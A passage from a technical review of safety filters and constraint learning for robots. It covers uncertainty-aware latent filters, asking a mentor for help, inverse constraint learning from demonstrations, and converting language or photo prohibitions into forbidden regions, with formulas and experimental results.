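$$\tilde{h} = \min\{h(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

with a positive constant κ. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a transition with u = 0.9 gets a margin of −0.4, however safe the classifier considers the latent. The researchers then compute the safety value from the new margin in the usual way. The filter can therefore turn the robot back before it reaches a point where it can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory, much as it brakes before a wall.

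They set ε by conformal calibration on recordings not used in training. Since these recordings contain only familiar situations, the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar situations the filter misses.

In one test, a simulated car had to stay within a band across the map. It learned from 1,000 recordings in which the car never left the band. The resulting safety value recognised 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. An alternative that checked only whether the predicted latent looked familiar recognised 56% of unsafe states, which would be expected if the world model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar pictures.

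This is one of the few tests in which the danger was completely missing from training. But the filter recognised the forbidden area only because the car had never been there. If the area had been a car park, the recordings, and therefore the filter, would have been the same.

Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

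| What the filter treats as failure | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Time steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar situations, trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

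Adding disagreement to the known failures reduced the failure rate by a third but made the filter intervene five times as often. The last version measured uncertainty without separating disagreement from ordinary unpredictability. It had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

For a real robot arm playing *Jenga*, the world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended with the tower collapsing. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter that used only known failures. The recordings included the same tower and blocks, but not most of the ways the tower can fall.

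One objection is that most new things are harmless. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot is working, so their tests don't show how the filter would respond if someone changed the tablecloth. More varied recordings would help with such changes, but the filter still couldn't distinguish a strange rug from a shaft, because u measures how much the networks disagree, not how bad the outcome could be.

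### When all the networks agree and are wrong

The opposite problem occurs when a dangerous situation looks familiar. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that drives one and a half times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. The world model had learned from 1,500 recordings that did not include the zone. When the car entered the zone, the disagreement between UNISafe's networks stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks had all learned the normal speed, so they made the same mistake.

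Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the world model's prediction error while the robot is running. It uses recent errors to choose a radius r, then searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted latent ẑ:

$$\bar{V} = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le r} V(z)$$

Suppose the next predicted latent has a value of 0.35, the value falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the filter accepts an action if the lowest possible value within a set radius of that latent is above 0.15. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest possible value is 0.25, so the filter accepts the action. If the errors grow and the radius rises to 0.3, the lowest possible value is 0.05, so the fallback policy takes over.

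The radius is a quantile of the past errors, and a method called *adaptive conformal inference* adjusts which quantile the filter uses. In the experiments, the target was for 20% of new errors to exceed the radius. The filter moves up by 4 percentage points after each error that exceeds the radius, for example from the 80% to the 84% quantile, and down by 1 point after each error that doesn't. These steps balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. The designer uses earlier recordings to set an upper limit on the radius, which prevents the search from reaching latents that correspond to no real situation. The robot starts with the radius at this limit and becomes less cautious if the predictions are accurate.

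The adjustment limits how often errors exceed the uncapped radius even if the data change over time. It therefore does not need the exchangeability that ordinary conformal calibration requires, although the upper limit on the radius does need it. Under the combined theorem, with the settings for a simulated arm, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 47% of the steps in a 100-step episode. This bound approaches 30% for very long episodes. The guarantee is weak, and it covers errors in the latent rather than physical damage such as a broken vase.

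The experiments are more encouraging. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. In another experiment, a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures. When the world model received images ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

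They also tested the simulated arm that carries a globe past a vase, with deliberate mismatches between the world model and the simulation. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The new filter had more failures but completed the task most often. This supports the objection that novelty is often harmless, at least in tasks with many kinds of contact, where the networks may disagree more often.

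However, a prediction error appears only after something unexpected has happened. On a slippery floor, the robot has time to react because it first slides a little further than predicted. At an open shaft, the first large error may come when a wheel is already over the edge. Disagreement at least offers a chance of a warning before the robot gets there.

### Looking for the worst plausible outcome

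In the fried egg example, the agent has learned about the danger but can't predict it. Seo and Bajcsy built a filter for such cases that assumes the worst plausible outcome of each action, but "plausible" is hard to define. If the filter is allowed to consider any latent, it can find a disastrous outcome for every action.

A second network learns to change the world model's predictions to make the robot fail, while the robot's safety policy learns to resist it. The altered prediction must stay close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and the resulting latents must resemble those in the recordings. Conformal calibration sets both limits, but training enforces them through penalties, so the second network can violate them slightly.

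The second limit is essential. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The researchers varied the sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness without giving the robot this information. The table shows results for one of the task policies over 2,000 trials.

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average outcome | 45% | 54% |
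| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 46% | 50% |
| Worst outcome, familiar latents only | 73% | 19% |
| Worst outcome, unfamiliar latents allowed | 0% | 43% |

When the second network could use unfamiliar latents, it made blocks fall in physically impossible ways, and the arm never completed the task. Sampling ten outcomes did little better than the average, probably because ten samples rarely include the harmful outcomes.

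The researchers also replayed 100 successful sequences of actions under 20 combinations of weight, friction and bounciness. With their filter, 77 sequences avoided failure under all 20 combinations, compared with 11 with the filter that used the average.

UNISafe counts unfamiliar outcomes as failures, while Seo and Bajcsy's second network is meant to ignore them. That network can therefore find a rare outcome that the world model has learned to represent, but not one that was missing from the recordings.

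### Asking for help

If an agent can't tell whether something new is dangerous, it can ask a person. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take a break while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it is about to enter a new room. They added that the agent must then never fail to ask when it meets a new danger.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when such an arrangement can be safe. In each round, the agent receives a description x of its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action y. The agent never observes this chance. Over T rounds, the aim is to do nearly as well as the mentor, whose policy is πᵐ, so the agent should keep its *regret* small:

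$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\bigl(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Each product is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. Ordinary learning theory usually requires only that the average loss per round become small, which is too lenient here because small risks add up over many rounds.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to situations other than the one it asked about. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption *local generalization*. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

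$$\left| \mu_t\bigl(x, \pi^m(x)\bigr) - \mu_t\bigl(x, \pi^m(x')\bigr) \right| \;\le\; L\,\| x - x' \|$$

In words, using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them.

Their first theorem shows that even with this assumption, and even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. The second theorem shows that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple policies, there is an algorithm for which regret and the share of rounds with questions both approach zero as T grows.

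"Sufficiently simple" can mean having a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is roughly the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on any learner. Even a rule such as "stop if the wall is closer than some distance c" has an infinite Littlestone dimension. If the agent knows that the mentor stops at 0.5 m and drives on at 0.6 m, an opponent can present a distance between the two, then one in the remaining gap, and so on forever. The theorem also covers such rules, which have a finite *VC dimension* (a weaker measure of complexity), provided that the choice of situations is random enough. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 5 m, only 2% fall between 0.5 and 0.6 m, and each answer from the mentor in that range narrows the gap.

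The theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit, so it doesn't give the number of questions a particular robot will need. It also assumes that the agent can get an answer before it has to act. A robot moving at 2 m/s may not have time for that. Saunders and colleagues note that human intervention requires an environment slow enough for people to respond.

Asking makes harmless novelty less of a problem, because the robot asks one question about a strange rug instead of stopping for good. A danger that looks familiar is still a problem, because local generalization requires that some numerical description of the situation, the x in the formula, has the required property. Any description with that property will do, and the algorithm doesn't need to know its details or L.

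Suppose the mentor has told the robot that it can drive over a dark rug, and the robot then reaches a shaft that looks almost the same. Stopping is safe and driving on is certain to be catastrophic, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 1. If the two descriptions are only 0.01 apart, L has to be at least 100. With L = 100, the assumption guarantees an added risk of at most 1% only for situations within 0.0001 of the rug, so one answer from the mentor covers very few other situations. If a depth sensor adds a number that puts the rug and the shaft 2 units apart, this pair requires an L of only 0.5. If the two descriptions are identical, no value of L is large enough.

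## What can be learned about forbidden states from people's behaviour and judgements?

A robot that asks a mentor about unfamiliar situations gets one answer per question. It can also learn by watching, because people show what they avoid whenever they carry out a task. In the lava grid, the straight route earns 46 and the detour earns 40. If someone who knows the grid and wants a high score takes the detour, something on the straight route is probably forbidden.

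*Inverse constraint learning* turns this reasoning into a method. The learner receives *demonstrations*, which are recordings of an expert (a person or a well-trained policy) doing a task without breaking any rules. It also has the reward function the expert was trying to maximise. It then looks for a constraint that explains why the expert passed up behaviour that would have earned more reward.

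The learner needs to know the reward because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone may take the detour to avoid lava or because they like the view from the top row. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, so the usual methods take the reward as given.

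### Banning what the expert passed up

The method alternates between two steps. First, the learner trains a policy to get as much reward as the current constraint allows. Then it changes the constraint to penalise what this policy does and the expert doesn't. Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop on a grid, and we can do the same on ours. Suppose that every demonstration takes ten moves and that together the demonstrations pass through every lava-free cell. The learner starts with no bans and doesn't know where the lava is.

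| Round | Best route the bans allow | Reward | New ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Along the bottom row | 46 | Lava cell in the bottom row |
| 2 | Up one row and across | 44 | Lava cell in that row |
| 3 | Up two rows and across | 42 | Lava cell in that row |
| 4 | Through the gap at the top | 40 | None |

In the fourth round, the policy earns as much as the expert and enters no cell that the expert avoided, so the loop stops.

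Qadri and colleagues use a version of this loop that Konwoo Kim and others formulated as a game in 2023. Let J(π, c) be the total penalty that policy π collects per episode under constraint c. After n rounds, the learner picks the constraint

$$c_n = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(J(\pi_i, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\bigr)$$

where π₁ to πₙ are the policies found so far and π_E is the expert's. The next policy maximises reward while keeping its total penalty below a small limit. In the first round on the grid, a penalty of 1 for the lava cell in the bottom row scores 1 − 0 = 1, because only the policy enters that cell. A penalty for the goal cell scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one for the gap scores 0 − 1 = −1. With several tasks, the learner averages these differences over the tasks.

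The result depends on the available demonstrations. If the expert always went up the left edge and down the right one, the learner could not tell which of the three cells between start and goal to ban. It might ban all three, which would be too cautious. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes a method that requests more demonstrations, chosen to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

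Lava that doesn't lie between the agent and its reward is harder to detect. If there were also lava in a corner that no good route crosses, the policy would never enter that corner, so the learner would have no reason to ban it. The agent would then be unprepared for a new task whose best route leads through the corner.

### The wall or the point of no return

Suppose an expert demonstrates driving the robot with weak brakes down the corridor many times without hitting the wall. At the 8.5 m mark, the expert drives at speeds up to 1.73 m/s but never faster, because a faster robot could not stop in time. The expert may be thinking only of the wall, but would behave the same way if someone had banned every combination of position and speed from which the robot cannot stop in time.

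Qadri and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let F be the failure set, U the unsafe set and P(π) whatever the expert maximises. Then

$$\arg\max_{\pi \text{ never enters } F} P(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi \text{ never enters } U} P(\pi)$$

Any policy that enters U will end up in F, and U contains F, so a policy avoids F exactly when it avoids U. Banning F therefore allows the same policies as banning U, and the best policies are the same under either ban. This means demonstrations alone can't show which ban the expert had in mind.

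Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the learner ends up with U. The expert must maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so that it visits every safe state at least occasionally. The first policy must do the same without any bans, so that it visits the unsafe states too. Finally, the learner must find the best possible classifier for telling the policy's states from the expert's. That classifier gives each state the value

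$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ(s) measures how often each of them visits s. If the policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the value is log 2, or about 0.69. In an unsafe state, the expert's share is zero, so the value is infinite. It is finite everywhere else, so a single round is enough to identify U.

Real experts don't visit every safe state. Demonstrations of many different tasks help, because each can miss some safe states as long as together they cover them all. But a safe state that no demonstration visits looks just like an unsafe one.

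Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on the two simulated cars and the round obstacle mentioned earlier. The command limits were ±1.5 for the agile car and ±0.7 for the other, and disturbances pushed both cars off course. Trained policies that knew the obstacle's location generated about 200 demonstrations for each car, with different starts and goals. The learned constraints resembled the unsafe sets that the researchers computed on a grid of 8 million points. They attribute the remaining errors to areas that the demonstrations hardly covered. Because the demonstrations came from trained policies, the test doesn't show how well the result holds for people, who are less consistent.

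The agile car's unsafe set hardly extended beyond the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile robots, and Qadri and colleagues say this gave the impression that the method always recovers the failure set.

### Borrowing another robot's constraint

A constraint learned from a robot's demonstrations depends on that robot's brakes. A robot with strong brakes becomes too cautious if it uses a constraint learned from a robot with weak brakes, as it would with any unsafe set taken from that robot.

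In the other direction, the constraint is too lax for a filter that checks only the next state. If the robot with weak brakes passes the 8.5 m mark at 2 m/s, it doesn't reach the borrowed forbidden set until the 9.5 m mark. Even if it brakes fully over that metre, it is still moving at 1.41 m/s at the 9.5 m mark, too fast to stop in time.

A policy trained to respect the same constraint with the robot's own brakes would learn to slow down in time. The borrowed constraint doesn't make the robot too cautious in the corridor, although Qadri and colleagues argue that borrowing a moderately agile robot's constraint has that effect. Any drive that is safe with weak brakes also stays out of the strong-braked robot's unsafe set, so the constraint excludes none of those drives. The same is true whenever the robot that supplies the constraint can do everything the borrower can.

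For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics and banning only the states that every robot's constraint forbids. At the 8.5 m mark, this would ban only speeds above 2.45 m/s, the limit for the robot with strong brakes. Adding more agile robots would shrink the forbidden set further, towards the wall itself.

### What the features leave out

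The learner can ban only what its features distinguish. Suppose it receives the robot's position but not its speed. The expert has often been at the 8.5 m mark, so the learner has to allow that position at any speed. It bans only the positions the expert never reaches, which are those at the wall and beyond. Without speed as a feature, the learner therefore recovers the failure set instead of the unsafe set. A filter that checks only the next state would then brake far too late, but the ban is correct whatever brakes the robot has. Qadri and colleagues suggest using features that don't depend on the dynamics as another way to make constraints transferable.

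Other omissions are simply harmful. If the expert avoids white rugs but drives over dark ones, a learner without a colour feature can't ban only the white ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, where the right distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. A learner without a weather feature may allow a distance in heavy rain that drivers kept only on dry roads.

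*One-class decision trees* make the role of the features easy to see. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses such a tree to draw boxes around the feature values that occur in the demonstrations, and bans everything outside them. In the paper's example, an expert moves from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around a forbidden area. The tree fits two boxes to the demonstrations, which gives six rules. The method then trains a policy to seek reward and keeps only the rules that this policy often breaks. The one remaining rule bans positions with x between 0.1 and 0.7 and y above 0.3. Like the loop on the grid, this step discards rules about dangers that lie away from any reward.

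People can read these rules and spot mistakes. The tree trained on recordings of German motorway traffic learned sensible limits on speed and distance, but also a rule that pushes the car towards the left or middle lane. Baert and colleagues call that rule debatable.

They also transferred rules between two simulated robots (a point-shaped one and a car) and between two tasks (reaching a goal and pushing a box to it). The table shows the results for the point-shaped robot. A higher cost means more violations of the true rule about hazard areas.

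| Source of the rules | New task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot, reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Same robot, pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Same robot, pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Same robot, reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

With the car's rules for the same task, the robot earned nearly its usual reward, but the cost rose by almost half. The rules learned from pushing were so strict that the robot earned almost no reward when it used them to reach a goal. The rules learned from reaching a goal were too lax for pushing, and the cost doubled. Both tasks required the robot to avoid the same kind of hazard, so the rules must also have reflected how the expert went about each task. The features already included the distance to the nearest hazard in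 16 directions, so the tree didn't have to learn what counts as a hazard.

Deeper trees fit the demonstrations more closely, so they rule out more safe states that the expert did not visit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this problem with value estimates that combine expected reward with each state's estimated safety. The resulting policy can depart from the demonstrations for a high reward, at some risk of an unsafe step.

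### Learning rules about order

Suppose an expert robot stays off blue areas until it has visited a green one, then crosses them freely. The demonstrations show the robot on blue, so a constraint on single states can't ban blue areas. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) instead learn constraints as temporal logic formulas, which can express "always" and "until".

A genetic algorithm builds the formulas by recombining and altering parts of earlier ones. A formula scores zero if any demonstration breaks it. Otherwise, its score is the share of earlier runs by learned policies that break it. A new policy is then learned to gain reward while obeying the best formula, using an automaton to track past events, and its runs help test the formulas in the next round.

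In one navigation task, the agent always had to stay more than 0.2 from red areas. It also had to stay more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm learned almost the same rule, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Of the runs that obeyed the learned rule, 1.3% broke the true one. When the true rule was to visit red, green and blue areas in that order, 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one.

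Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the learned rules in larger workspaces, with different numbers, sizes and positions of coloured areas. They also tested a roller on wavy surfaces and a gripper that had to insert a peg into holes tilted by up to 90°. The demonstrations had included tilts of at most 10°. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every new environment. The five other methods broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except one method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start.

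On the peg task, however, ILCL's violation rate was 63.3%. A single bad time step counts as a violation, and the training method can trade small violations for reward. In one example for this task, only 11.2% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule, so many of the violations probably occurred because the policies didn't follow the formula. All the methods also received features related to the true rules, such as the distance to the nearest red area, so the tests don't show whether ILCL could learn a rule about colours from camera images.

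### Imagining what the expert could have gained

In the loop on the grid, the policy has to enter the lava before the learner can ban it. This is harmless in a simulator, but not every robot has one. Some methods use recordings of unsafe behaviour instead, but someone has to collect them. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward.

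Their method learns the dynamics from the demonstrations, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions over a short stretch. For each altered stretch, it adds the predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the agent could still collect afterwards. In the lava grid, an expert in the cell to the left of the lava could reach the goal six moves sooner by going straight on. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the estimates are exact, any altered stretch with a higher total than the expert's must break the hidden constraint somewhere. A neural network then learns to penalise these stretches while allowing the demonstrations.

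In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the forbidden areas learned by the new method and the true ones was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings with possible violations. On five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraints, but in some cases they received less reward.

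The proof shows only that at least one step in the stretch breaks the constraint, but the network learns to penalise the stretch on average, so it may ban some safe steps as well. The dynamics model may also predict poorly in the places the expert avoided, because it has learned only from the expert's behaviour.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

An agent can also show imagined behaviour to a person and ask for a judgement. When people blocked unsafe actions in Atari games, they had to wait for the agent to attempt a catastrophe. *ReQueST*, an early method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, removes this wait by creating the examples itself. It learns a model of the environment from random behaviour and searches for the imagined sequence τ that maximises

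$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here J(τ) measures how useful a judgement of the sequence τ would be, and p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the model. If λ is zero, the sequences may make no sense to a person, and if λ is too high, they show only ordinary behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. The first selects sequences on which several reward networks disagree, and the second selects sequences unlike those the person has already judged. The third selects sequences with the highest predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good. The fourth selects sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe states. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks learn from these labels before the agent starts work.

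In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. DeepMind's summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), explains that methods which ask only about the agent's actual behaviour are unlikely to learn about the trap, because the agent finds the goal at once and stops exploring. These methods failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST asks about hypothetical behaviour. Its networks recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

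An expert starting in the lower left corner would also have no reason to go near the trap, so inverse constraint learning would probably have missed it too. The trap stayed in the same place, though, so the agent faced a new starting point but not a new kind of danger. The users in these experiments were simulated.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a 3D world without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring this world to provide data for the model, and the judgements took another 10 hours. For each short clip of imagined behaviour, a person drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and turned negative near the edge.

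The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. The process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena, and most of these falls happened while people were exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without any recordings of falls, the finished agent was about as safe. The model didn't need to predict a fall, probably because the people judged how close the agent was to the edge.

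Judgements can also make it easier to switch to a different robot. If people label only actual crashes, their labels mark the failure set, which doesn't depend on a robot's brakes. Reddy and colleagues kept the dynamics the same in their tests, so they did not check whether such labels transfer between robots. Labels that mark a robot as too close to an edge transfer less well, because "too close" depends on how quickly the robot can stop.

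People can judge only what the model can show them. If the model has no data about open shafts, its simulated robot may cross one unharmed, and the person watching would have no reason to label the crossing unsafe.

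## Can a prohibition be stated in ordinary language or shown by an example?

The owner of a household robot would rather say "don't carry drinks over my laptop", or show the robot a photo of something that must not happen, than judge ten hours of imagined clips to specify one prohibition. A safety filter can't check a sentence or a photo directly, so the robot first has to turn it into a map, a region or a margin.

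The robot can make three kinds of error. It may misunderstand the sentence, for example by not counting soup as a drink. It may fail to recognize the laptop because the lid is closed and it looks like a folder. Or it may understand the rule and see the laptop, but misjudge what an action will cause and spill soup on the keyboard. If the errors are independent and the robot avoids each one in 95% of cases, it avoids all three in only about 86%.

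### Rules in a stranger's words

An early benchmark mainly tested whether agents understand the sentence. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced HazardWorld, in which an agent collects objects while obeying a rule written in English. They paid online workers to write the rules. Each worker saw a picture of a grid and a few facts, such as "Dangerous Block: lava" and "Number of Times: 5", and had to explain the rule to another person. A student then removed useless answers such as "asdf". This left 984 sentences for the grids and 2,381 for a simulated robot, of three kinds:

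| Kind of rule | What it restricts | Example from the grids |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | Number of visits | "The water should only be stepped on a max of 5 times." |
| Relational | Distance | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" |
| Sequential | What the agent may do after some event | "Water will trigger grass to become dangerous." |

Ordinary language doesn't always distinguish budgetary prohibitions from sequential ones. "You can get in lava, but only once" is in the budgetary group and "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once" is in the sequential group, although both allow exactly one visit.

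The agent has two parts, an *interpreter* and a policy network. The interpreter receives the sentence and the 7 × 7 cells around the agent. It outputs a map of the same size, with a 1 in every cell that the rule concerns and a 0 elsewhere, and a separate number ĥ for how many violations the rule allows. The policy network receives this map along with the ordinary observation. In each marked cell, it also receives the number

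$$\text{violations so far} - \hat{h}$$

If the rule allows two visits to lava, the lava cells start at −2. They reach 0 after two visits, and a third visit raises them to 1 and breaks the rule. For sequential rules, the interpreter has a memory and should leave the map empty until the triggering event. It therefore has to learn what a designer would otherwise write as an automaton.

Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on recordings of random movement for which they had the correct maps and limits. They then trained the policy, using costs computed from the interpreter's maps. When they trained both together, the policy learned from the interpreter's early mistakes.

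The grid experiments used 787 sentences and 10,000 maps for training, and the other 197 sentences and 5,000 new maps for testing. The task also changed in testing, where a key that had earned 3 points in training now subtracted 3. The policy could practise the new task but received no penalties for breaking rules, so it had to rely on the interpreter.

Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times more reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations than the methods they compared. One of these, a single network that took in the sentence and the observation together, broke more rules on the new task and in most cases earned little reward. With a separate interpreter, the agent can change its policy without changing how it reads rules. It can also obey two rules at once, without retraining, by adding their maps. The researchers say the absolute scores still left a lot of room for improvement.

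The tests used new wording, layouts and rewards but the same underlying rules as training. Every rule concerned lava, water or grass, so the results don't show what the agent would do with "stay out of the acid". The interpreter apparently learned its vocabulary only from the training sentences, so it probably couldn't interpret the word "acid".

A pretrained language model has been trained on many other texts that mention acid. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) mention a method by Lou and others, from January 2024, that uses such models to predict the cost of a state from a sentence, so nobody has to write a cost function. Dong and Zhu's own method, TTCT, judges whole episodes instead of single states. In one of their example rules, the agent starts with 10 health points and loses 3 each time it touches lava. The fourth touch is fatal, so the effect of a touch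 depends on how many came before it.

TTCT turns the episode so far into one vector and the sentence into another, and compares them by *cosine similarity*:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training makes an episode similar to the sentences it violates and dissimilar to the others. It also makes the similarity rise only at the step where the violation happens. Nobody has to mark dangerous cells, but the method needs recorded episodes matched with the rules they broke.

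A second part of TTCT spreads the cost over the earlier steps. If the rule is not to touch lava after grass, stepping on grass doesn't break the rule but makes a violation possible, so the agent gets an early signal. Dong and colleagues report violation rates up to four times lower than for agents trained with the true cost, which comes only once the rule is broken.

### From a sentence to a region of space

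In a grid, a rule about lava applies to the cells that contain lava, but a rule against holding a drink over a laptop applies to the air above the laptop, which a collision map shows as free space. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to find such rules and turn them into regions that a robot arm must avoid.

The system first builds a 3D map of the room from 50 to 200 colour and depth images. It divides the map into objects, each represented by a cloud of points, and labels them from a standard list of indoor categories. It then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each object in turn, given what the arm is holding. If the arm is holding a cup of water, for example, the queries cover whether it is unsafe to hold the cup above, under or around the laptop. They cover 12 such relations in all, as well as whether the arm needs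 extra caution near the object and whether it may rotate what it holds.

When a robot arm carries a cup of water, holding it above a laptop is unsafe. The arm should be cautious near the laptop and must not tilt the cup. It may carry a dry sponge over the laptop at any angle. The forbidden region therefore depends on what the robot is holding, even when nothing in the room has moved.

To create the region above the laptop, the system copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. In the simplest case, the surface is an ellipsoid with the margin

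$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^2 - 1$$

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the region, and a, b and c are the region's half-widths. Suppose a = 0.2 m, b = 0.15 m and c = 0.5 m. If the gripper is 0.25 m above the centre, then h = 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the position is forbidden. If it moves 0.3 m to the side at the same height, h = 2.25 + 0.25 − 1 = 1.5. Other exponents make the shape more like a box, and several shapes together can follow a laptop's keyboard and screen.

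A control barrier function then corrects the arm's movements as little as possible. "Caution" limits how fast the margin h may fall. In one demonstration, the limit was h² normally and a quarter of that with caution. At h = 0.4, the margin could fall at a rate of up to 0.16 normally and 0.04 with caution.

Brunke and colleagues had a person steer a real robot arm through several scenes by remote control. Each row of the table shows the share of time steps in which the arm broke a rule, averaged over five runs.

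| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with language rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The rules in this count include the ones the language model generated. The zeros show that the filter kept the arm out of the regions it was given, but they don't show that the model generated every rule a person would want.

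Brunke and colleagues checked the model's rules separately, against a list of more than 50 correct ones. When they asked for all the rules in a single question, the model found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of the rules it gave were correct. When they asked about one pair of objects and one relation at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its rules were correct. Unnecessary rules are safer than missing ones, although on a cluttered table they could leave the arm little room to move. The researchers revised their questions until the results on this list were good enough, so the model may miss more rules in a new kitchen.

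The arm's success also depends on the map's labels. If the closed laptop is labeled as a folder, GPT-4o gets a question about folders, and even a perfect answer may not protect the laptop. In these tests, nothing in the scene moved except what the arm moved, and the system already had the held object's shape.

### Showing the robot a picture

Some prohibitions are easier to show than to describe. Suppose a robot pushes sweets across a table with a brush, and the owner wants to keep one part of the table clear today and another tomorrow. Neither part has a name, but with the method in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the owner can give the robot a photo of sweets lying where they must not go.

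AnySafe extends the latent safety filter, which normally has a classifier for one fixed kind of failure. Here the margin depends on how similar the present latent z is to the latent z_c of the owner's photo:

$$h(z; z_c) = \sigma - \text{sim}\bigl(P(z), P(z_c)\bigr)$$

P is a small network called the *projector*, and σ is a threshold. With σ = 0.8, a scene whose similarity to the photo is 0.9 has a margin of −0.1 and counts as a failure. A scene with a similarity of 0.5 has a margin of 0.3.

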